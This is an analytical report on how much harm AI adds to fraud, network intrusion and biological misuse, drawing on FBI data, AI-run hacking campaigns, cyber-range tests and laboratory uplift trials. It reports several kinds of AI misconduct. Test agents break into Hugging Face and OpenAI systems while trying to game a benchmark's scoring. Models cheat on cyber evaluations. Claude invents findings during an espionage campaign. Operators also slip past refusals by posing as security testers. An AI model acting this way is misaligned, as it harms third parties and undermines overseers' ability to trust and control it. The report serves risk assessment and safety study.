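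The FBI's AI tag means only that a complaint mentions AI. It would include someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading" scheme run entirely by people, and miss someone who chatted with a machine for months without suspecting it. A mention also doesn't show that AI caused the loss. The FBI has a similar tag for cryptocurrency, which covers $11.4 billion, more than half of all losses, but many of those victims would presumably have lost money by bank transfer if cryptocurrency did not exist.

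The FBI notes that investment losses tagged as AI-related are far below the $8.6 billion total for investment scams, and infers that many victims don't realise AI was involved. That is plausible, but the gap doesn't show it, because the gap would also appear if most investment scams didn't use AI.

Because 2025 is the first year with the tag, there is no trend in AI-related losses to examine. The trend in all reported losses doesn't clearly show an effect of AI either. Losses rose by 64 percent in 2021 and 49 percent in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT existed. In the three years since, they have risen by 21, 33 and 26 percent. In dollars, the last two increases were the largest, at more than $4 billion each. Whether fraud seems to have slowed or sped up since AI arrived therefore depends on whether the baseline is the earlier percentage growth or steady dollar increases.

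### How much would have happened anyway

The share of scams that use AI is a poor guide to the harm AI adds. Suppose that scams cost victims $100 million in a year and that scams using AI account for 30 percent of this, or $30 million. If criminals would have taken 80 percent of that $30 million without AI, by writing the messages themselves or using older translation software, then AI added $6 million in losses.

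| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| All scam losses | $100 million |
| Losses in scams that used AI (30%) | $30 million |
| Part that criminals would have taken anyway (80% of $30 million) | $24 million |
| Added by AI | $6 million |

AI has added 6 percent of the losses, a fifth of what its share of scams would suggest. Without AI, losses would have been $94 million instead of $100 million, so AI raised them by about 6.4 percent. Lukosiute and colleagues' multiplication requires this kind of percentage, measured against the baseline without AI.

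The 80 percent has to refer to money, not scams. If AI helps a scammer take $50,000 from someone who would otherwise have lost $40,000, the scam would have happened anyway, but AI still added $10,000. The calculation also has to include displacement, where AI changes who commits a crime or who suffers it without changing the total. A scam compound worker who uses AI to write in Portuguese may find a victim in Brazil. If the worker would otherwise have spent those hours defrauding someone in Taiwan, the Brazilian's loss is real, but total losses may not have changed. A victim whose savings go to a gang that uses AI might have lost them to another gang a month later.

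A different error comes from counting only the losses in which someone noticed AI. Suppose that victims in the example recognise AI in one-seventh of the $30 million lost to scams that used it. They would then attribute $4.3 million to AI, which matches the FBI's 4.3 percent but is less than the $6 million AI added. If criminals would have taken only half of the $30 million without AI, AI added $15 million, and $4.3 million is even further below the true figure. If they would have taken 95 percent of it anyway, AI added only $1.5 million, and $4.3 million is nearly three times too high. The FBI's figure is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the harm AI adds.

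Americans reported losing $20.9 billion in 2025, so the range of 1.5 to 15 percent comes to about $300 million to $3.1 billion. No study has measured the share that criminals would have taken anyway, and the 30 percent is also an assumption.

### What refusals could prevent

Even if the harm AI adds is near the top of that range, refusals would prevent only part of it, because most of the text fraudsters need is harmless in itself. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used content filters, and the filters flagged none of them, because a scammer gaining someone's trust writes much like a friend. Heiding and colleagues similarly argue that a good phishing email may differ from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions.

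Refusals seem to work better against openly criminal requests. Hughes and colleagues found that forum members had grown frustrated with mainstream chatbots by late 2024 because most ways around the safeguards stopped working within days. Members who switched to unrestricted models on their own computers got slower and much worse results.

For fraud, monitoring an account's behavior over time is probably more promising than judging messages one by one, since an account courting dozens of people at once would look odd even if each message were harmless. Professional gangs would try to evade this monitoring too. Of the 34 insiders who described their use of ChatGPT, 30 said that workers had instructions to access it through software that hides their location.

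## Intrusion: AI-run campaigns and the tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Fraudsters use AI mostly to write messages, but hackers have used it to carry out most of an attack on a computer network, so AI's role is easier to see in intrusion than in fraud. The harm AI adds is still hard to measure, because some of the groups involved belong to organisations that were breaking into networks long before they had AI.

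### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The company confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

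Human operators chose the targets and built the software that divided each attack into small tasks. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, found weak points, broke in and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators stepped in at a few points to approve the break-in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

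If staff time were the only limit on such a group, having humans do only 10 to 20 percent of the work would let the same people run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller because the operators had to check Claude's results. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work. The group also seems to have failed to break into most of its 30 or so targets, and Anthropic gives no success rate for the same group without AI.

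The group had plenty of resources and relied mainly on free, standard security-testing tools, so it could probably have attacked any one of these organisations without Claude. AI probably mainly increased N, the number of attempts, by letting the group attack many targets at once. The result is even harder to price because the victims lost secrets rather than money, and GovAI's cybercrime total excludes such losses.

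Outsiders can check little of Anthropic's account because the company names no victims and publishes none of the technical traces that would help other security teams look for the same intruders. Anthropic inferred its estimate of the AI's autonomy, 80 to 90 percent, from the pace and pattern of requests to its own model. The company also urges security teams to adopt AI for defence, which it sells, though none of this makes the account false.

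Refusals did not stop the campaign because the operators pretended to work for security firms testing their clients' defences, and each small task looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic noticed the attack because it went on for so long, then banned the accounts and notified affected organisations. Those warnings may have prevented some harm that the group would have caused even without AI.

### Criminals and spies in 2026

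A criminal campaign from early 2026 shows more clearly what AI does for a less skilled attacker. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report by Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes how a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 firewalls that guarded the edge of company networks in over 55 countries within about five weeks. AWS found the attacker's plans, tools and notes on a publicly accessible server. The attacker had used at least two commercial AI services to write software and plan the work. AWS rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium, and thinks a campaign of this scale would once have taken a much larger and more skilled team.

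The notes also recorded many failures. The attacker got in where owners had left devices exposed to the internet with weak passwords and no second login check. Against better defences the attacker usually gave up, and could not adapt when an AI-written plan didn't fit the target. So AI seems to have greatly increased the number of attempts but hardly changed the chance of success against a well-protected network.

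Even so, AI added fewer than 600 victims, because some organisations owned several of the 600 firewalls and other criminals might well have found the same weak passwords. AWS saw preparations that often come before ransomware, but it reports no ransom payments, so the financial harm is unknown.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also describes more capable attackers, including a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic connects with public reporting on the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. The group's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malicious software, and rebuilt the software if they could. Such a group can spy without AI, but automatic rebuilding greatly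 reduces the time and money it loses when defenders learn to recognise its tools. Anthropic says that capable attackers can now outpace new detections "at least in theory", which doesn't show that this group usually did.

Anthropic also disrupted suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing companies' data and demanding payment. One affiliate broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. In a separate case, attackers stole a victim's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking the identity of the key's owner would not have prevented this.

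ShinyHunters would have been stealing data in 2026 with or without AI. Anthropic acknowledges that this kind of crime predates AI, but says AI has increased its scale and severity. The company defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it, which is closer to added harm than to the performance ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues use. It then looks at the speed, scale and depth of each operation. Scale directly affects harm, since 200 victims lose more than 20. The effect of speed is less clear. One intruder went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. If the same theft had taken three days, the victim would have lost as much, unless someone had noticed in the meantime.

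Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what misuse usually looks like. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity, but that count doesn't measure damage. None of the intrusions in the September 2026 report involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic credits their safeguards, though attackers had also had little time to use the models, since Fable 5 came out only in June.

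The company concludes that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state hackers and lone operators. Its cases include a group of Chinese undergraduates running what CyberScoop calls an "exploit foundry". The firewall campaign supports a narrower conclusion, that AI let an unskilled attacker operate at scale but not beat good defences. But that campaign ended in February 2026, and tests in the following months found that newer models were much better at hacking.

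### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs some of these tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with deliberate weaknesses. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results on a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model worked alone and could use up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per attempt.

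Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on a network that controls industrial equipment.

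| Model | The Last Ones: full completions | Cooling Tower: full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

With ten attempts each, chance could easily produce a gap between three successes and six. The rise from zero is more convincing, especially as it fits AISI's other tests. On expert-level hacking puzzles that no model could solve before April 2025, the first version of Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time. AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, about a sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded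 that trend.

Success on the range shows ability, but added harm also depends on other things. The model starts inside the network, which a real attacker would first have to break into. Nobody defends the range, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. A real attacker also has to obtain the model, choose a victim and profit from the break-in. Converting a range score into dollars requires assumptions about all of these.

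As with phishing, the added harm depends on what the attacker could do without AI, which the range score doesn't measure. A gang that already employs a hacker who could complete the range would save about 20 hours of skilled work on each similar network, while a gang without one would gain a new ability.

Even with these limits, the results aren't reassuring. AISI says they show that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended company networks once it has access, and the firewall campaign showed that many real networks have weak defences. Performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better. However, AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a success may not always show the skill that the test was meant to measure.

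### Whether Mythos Preview was a large advance

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough that it first gave the model to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on many tests and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's release. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviews the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It separates two skills that an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software and writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw.

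For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Part of the public disagreement came from confusion between versions of Mythos Preview. An early version was close to GPT-5.5, but the one Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Several of the older benchmarks were also too easy to show a difference between the two models.

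The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations, publicly recorded serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April 2026 and by 262 percent in May. These figures may overstate the new model's effect, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using it, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. The security startup AISLE says that even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview.

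A test on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, comes closer to a controlled comparison because its developers had reportedly already run several AI tools over the code. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. But curl is only one program, and an unusually well-checked one, so this result can't settle whether Mythos Preview is better. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's practical advantages are probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

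If that is right, the harm a model like this could add depends on which skill attackers use. Blocking it from finding flaws would prevent little harm, because attackers could use other models. Blocking it from writing exploits could prevent more, but perhaps not for long, since models on the earlier trend would have reached the same score by about November 2026. The jump in reported flaws came from defenders inspecting their own software, so it counts as a benefit when calculating net harm. But repairs take time, and Epoch AI expects that wide access to these abilities would force organisations to fix flaws much faster or face many more successful attacks.

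Later models have continued to improve. On the security company Irregular's benchmark of complete attacks, Claude Mythos 5 finished 36.7 percent of its runs, compared with 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 16.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and stronger general models have appeared since, so the spring results on AISI's ranges probably understate what the best models can do now.

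### Few trials with human hackers

Fewer trials have compared people with and without AI in hacking than in biology, even though companies' cyber policies depend on that comparison. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, notes that almost all of its members' cyber thresholds refer to the uplift a model gives attackers. Several require the uplift to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves what these words mean.

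AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks in its suite of shorter hacking tests and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It uses these times to rate how hard each task is. They allow a comparison between an expert alone and a model alone, but they don't cover novices, with or without AI.

For the most capable models, the second omission matters more. When AI does nearly all of the work, a novice with AI should perform about as well as the AI alone, provided that the novice can set it up and doesn't interfere with it. The range results therefore roughly estimate the AI-assisted half of an uplift trial. For the other half, researchers would have to put novices on the same range with ordinary tools and count the steps they complete. As an invented example, if the model averaged 22 steps, the uplift would be very large if novices averaged two, but modest if free hacking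 tools got them to 15. Even a real result would apply only to undefended networks.

Researchers would also learn little about experts from such a trial. The Forum notes that companies mostly set thresholds for attackers with little skill and generally don't discuss state hackers, who may be able to do the most harm. AI may improve an expert's chance of success only slightly, but the espionage cases suggest it can let the same expert attack many more targets. To measure that, researchers would need to give participants many networks and a fixed amount of time, then count how many networks they broke into.

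### The break-in at Hugging Face

In all these cases, some of the harm might have happened without AI. That hardly applies to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed".

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some were impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thinks the agents'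 main aim was to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked so that they could trick it. They believed the scoring would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

The damage seems to have been limited. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's early account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported access to some internal data and credentials but no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire outside investigators. The agents also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

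Nearly all of this harm counts as added by AI. Without AI, there would have been no attempts in this incident, so the baseline expected harm is zero. The ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues propose does not work here because there was no human attacker whose performance AI could improve. A small deduction may be fair because criminals could have found the same flaws later and done worse, and Hugging Face has now fixed the ones that let the agents in.

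The safeguards that could have averted the harm differ from those that limit misuse by customers. Training a model to refuse criminals' requests doesn't help when nobody has requested an attack, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. Stronger isolation and a faster response would have helped. Axios reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, about two weeks before the attack, and that staff decided the evaluation could continue.

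Meanwhile, strict safeguards on other models hindered the defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse records of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders, the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because the records contained real attack commands. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, but a calculation of gross added harm would leave out the difficulty they caused for defenders.

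Other developers and testers have had similar incidents. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. AISI found that agents in one of its own routine cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations without permission. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. An estimate of added harm that counts only attempts by criminals would miss all of these incidents.

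## The 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices, and its reanalysis

Biology has uplift trials, which hacking mostly lacks. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks, and gave about half of them access to AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.2 percent of the people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it.

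### How the trial worked

Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The internet group could use search engines, textbooks and videos, and could read forums but not post on them. The AI group could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The trial therefore tested what the models could contribute, which may be more than the public could have got from them.

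The five tasks together were a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three formed the core series of steps: keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a virus in cells. The virus was harmless and couldn't replicate by itself. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately and measuring an amount of RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

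The scientists who judged the results didn't know which participants had used AI. Hong and colleagues had also registered their main measure, success at all three core tasks, before the trial began. Their main analysis includes the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions.

### Four people against five

The main result depends on the nine people who completed the core sequence, four of the 77 with AI and five of the 76 without it. The numbers of people below are calculated from the percentages that Hong and colleagues and Active Site published.

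| Task | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | +4 (−9 to +17) |
| Cell culture | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | +14 (−2 to +28) |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | −3 (−15 to +9) |
| Virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | +6 (−5 to +18) |
| Measuring RNA | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | +4 (−6 to +13) |
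| **All three core tasks** | **4 (5%)** | **5 (7%)** | **−1 (−10 to +7)** |

If two more people with AI had finished, the AI group would have been ahead. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also points out that one or two lucky participants can change the result.

The P value for the main comparison is 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would give the AI group a result at least this good about 76 percent of the time. This is not the probability that AI made no difference. A trial can fail to find a significant difference because there is none, or because it had too few successes to detect one.

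The trial's estimate of AI's effect is imprecise. Success on the core sequence was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, with a 95 percent interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. At the top of that interval, AI would have raised success from 6.6 to 13.5 percent. The ratio of success with AI to success without it was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI having made novices much less successful, and also with AI having doubled their chances. If AI doubled an attacker's chance of success and changed nothing else, it would double expected harm, so a developer can't treat this result as showing that AI has no effect.

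### Why the trial had so little power

Hong and colleagues expected the tasks to be much easier than they were. Based on pilot work, they assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would complete the core sequence. With a gap that large, about 75 people per group would have given them a 90 percent chance of a significant result.

Actual success rates were far lower, which left few successes to compare. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, their trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the success rate to about 17 percent, the chance would have been 73 percent. By a standard formula, detecting the smaller effect with 90 percent probability would take roughly 440 people in each group, nearly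 six times as many as Active Site had.

The trial is more informative about very large effects. An AI model that turned most novices into competent virologists would have produced an obvious difference even with 153 people, and the 2025 trial found no such difference.

### Signs of a smaller benefit

The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, most clearly in cell culture. Half of the AI group had succeeded at cell culture after about 31 days, compared with 45 days for the internet group. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all sessions, 51 of 64 with AI succeeded and 40 of 64 without it, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). This is decent but inconclusive evidence of a benefit, because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. Five independent tests would have about a 23 percent chance of producing at least one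 false positive. People who keep attending may also differ between the groups in ways that randomisation no longer balances.

AI also seems to have helped people get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results partly overlap, because someone who reaches a late step has normally completed the earlier ones, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be.

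Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pools the five tasks and allows for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a 95 percent interval of 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78 percent probability that AI helped at all. For a new, similar task, they estimated a multiplier of 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

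The pooled estimate is above 1 even though the AI group did slightly worse on the core sequence, because the model also uses the other results, on the assumption that AI's effects on different tasks are related. That is plausible, but the tasks with the most successes were also the easiest, and AI may help with those without helping with the hard ones. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. A modest benefit is probably the best single guess, but the evidence for it is weaker than a result from the planned analysis would have been.

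AI's largest benefit was in cell culture, but even if that benefit is real, it would do little to help novices complete the whole sequence. More than half of the internet group could already culture cells, while fewer than one in five managed cloning or virus production.

### What forecasters had expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the main result before it was known. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and the others were experts in biosecurity or virology.

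| Median prediction for the core sequence | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecasts imply a gain of 15 percentage points, which is well outside the trial's interval, but they also imply that AI would multiply success by about 2.3, which is within the trial's interval for that ratio. Forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed, but it is less clear that they were wrong about AI's relative effect. The virologists overestimated novices the most, perhaps because experienced people forget how hard the work was to learn. But their forecasts imply that AI would multiply success by only 1.3, which happens to be close to the pooled estimate.

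One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), says one of its main contributions was measuring what novices can do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. Five people with almost no experience, 6.6 percent of the group without AI, completed all three core tasks in 156 hours without a teacher. This doesn't mean that the same share of would-be attackers could make a dangerous virus. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, the participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project, and the trial's virus is considered easier to make than influenza. But a determined attacker could practise for longer than the trial's eight weeks.

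### The reanalysis of November 2026

In Hong and colleagues' transcripts, AI models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and materials. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study by a team from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examined how much these errors mattered. It concentrated on molecular cloning, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable way to join them before starting the laboratory work. AI should have been especially useful for these choices because they need only a computer.

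In the original data, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 people then succeeded at the task. These counts made it look as if nearly everyone had a good plan and most failed for lack of practical skill.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, and only some of those were right. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the participants' laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. They grouped the 77 people with AI as follows.

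| Outcome in molecular cloning | People with AI |
|---|---|
| Requested no materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used a workable choice and method, but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded. Under the original coding, the success rate would have been 12 out of 56, or 21 percent. So more people failed because of planning mistakes, and fewer because of the practical work, than it had seemed.

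The 41 percent rate may overstate how well everyone would have done with good advice. People who found the right plan may also have been more careful or more able at the bench, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed anyway. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, which is a generous assumption, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. The AI group's success rate would then have been 32 percent, compared with 18 percent for the internet group, and AI would have appeared to raise success by about three-quarters.

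These counts cover only people who had AI, so by themselves they don't show that AI's advice was worse than what the internet group found. Cloning was the only task on which the AI group did worse, which fits with bad advice holding people back, but the gap was just two people. The same count for the internet group would show how often people choose wrongly without AI advice.

Better cloning advice alone also couldn't have transformed the main result. Only 14 people with AI succeeded at virus production, so even if everyone in the group had succeeded at cloning, at most those 14, or 18 percent, could have completed the core sequence, unless saving time on cloning had helped more people finish the other tasks. Wrong advice probably explains part of the trial's null result, but novices also had trouble with other tasks.

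### Hands-on skill or weak models

People drew opposite conclusions from the trial. Some took it as confirmation that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the skills and judgement that experienced people find hard to put into words. On this view, better chatbots will have the same limitation, and AI adds little harm as long as attackers have to do the laboratory work themselves. Others thought the mid-2025 models were simply not good enough, in which case the result was already going out of date when it appeared.

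Several findings support the first view. Of the 29 people with a workable plan for cloning, 17 still failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique or a healthy cell looks like. Participants who used AI more did not do clearly better in cell culture. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group also became less convinced that AI was helping them.

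The reanalysis supports the second view. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the earlier models' consequential mistakes. They also handle badly written questions much better. This could matter a lot for novices, who often don't know what to ask or which details to include.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also written for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that no manual covers. They consider expert judgement a real barrier but basic laboratory skill a weak one, and point out that US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022.

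The trial partly supports them. Cell culture supposedly depends on skills learned from a mentor, yet 55 percent of the internet group managed it without one. The other 45 percent did not, despite eight weeks of paid work with all the equipment provided. The comparison with university graduates is also weak, since students have teachers who correct their mistakes. The need for basic skill seems to be a barrier that takes time to overcome, which would slow an attacker more than stop one.

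The two explanations are also hard to separate. A good enough model might supply some of the judgement that novices lack, for instance by identifying what had gone wrong from a photograph of their cells. In the trial, however, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image. The METR post notes that such a trial measures a model's ability combined with people's ability to use it, so it may understate what AI could do for someone who had learned to use it well.

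Current models still make mistakes in laboratory planning. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 149 changes that scientists had made to published procedures during real experiments. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 59.2 percent of the available marks, and the others earned between 34.1 and 47.1 percent. The trial used different tasks, so these scores don't contradict Rodriguez and colleagues' finding, but they are a reason not to assume that models no longer give wrong advice.

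### What would separate the two explanations

The most direct test would be to repeat the trial with current models and a new internet group. If weak models were the main barrier, the gap between the groups should grow. If practical skill was the main barrier, more people with AI should choose the right plan, but about as many as before should fail when they carry it out. Researchers would have to record the choice of plan and its execution separately from the start, based on what participants did rather than what they requested.

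A third group, given correct written instructions from an expert but no personal help, would make the result easier to interpret. If this group did hardly better than the internet group, even correct written advice would be of little use to novices, and a better model would have to help in another way, such as by spotting mistakes as people work. If it did much better, the difference between it and the AI group would show how much of the problem was bad advice.

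Active Site says it is committed to repeating the study, but there seem to be no published results yet from a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. Other trials have tested planning or computer work. Earlier hands-on studies were either pilots with ten people or fewer or much shorter than this trial. The METR post calls for trials about every six months, because companies released four new leading models while this one was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, but the post argues that money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run such a study. A team of four took more than a year to set this one up.

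A repeat of the same size could still be inconclusive. After learning the 2025 result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted that 7 percent of people with AI would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, and 11 percent in 2030. If the internet group stayed at 6.6 percent, a trial with about 76 people per group would detect the difference between 6.6 and 11 percent no more than about one time in four. It would detect a gain of 15 percentage points, the METR post's example of a larger effect, about four times in five.

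## Biology trials on paper and at the computer, and what experts infer from them

Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, so in most studies of AI and biological misuse, people write plans or answer questions and experts grade their work. The first of these studies found no clear benefit from AI. Newer ones have found large benefits, though mostly on tasks that involve no laboratory work.

### The early trials

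For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had 36 people role-playing as attackers plan a hypothetical biological attack. They worked in teams of three for up to 80 hours each. Some teams had only the internet, and the others also had one of two AI models. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. With only a dozen teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect. The models also had their usual safeguards, and refusals hindered the participants.

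*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, run by OpenAI, with 50 people with biology doctorates and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these gains was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided at most a mild uplift. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that refused less often. They may have gained more because they could better judge which answers to use, but the difference between the groups could also be chance.

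*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research available at the time and found it speculative or limited in its methods and transparency. Both trials tested models from 2023, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

### Anthropic's trials of written plans

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 contractors, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet-only group and made far fewer critical mistakes. Anthropic contrasts this with the null result from 2023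 and points to improved models. Removing the safeguards may also explain part of the difference.

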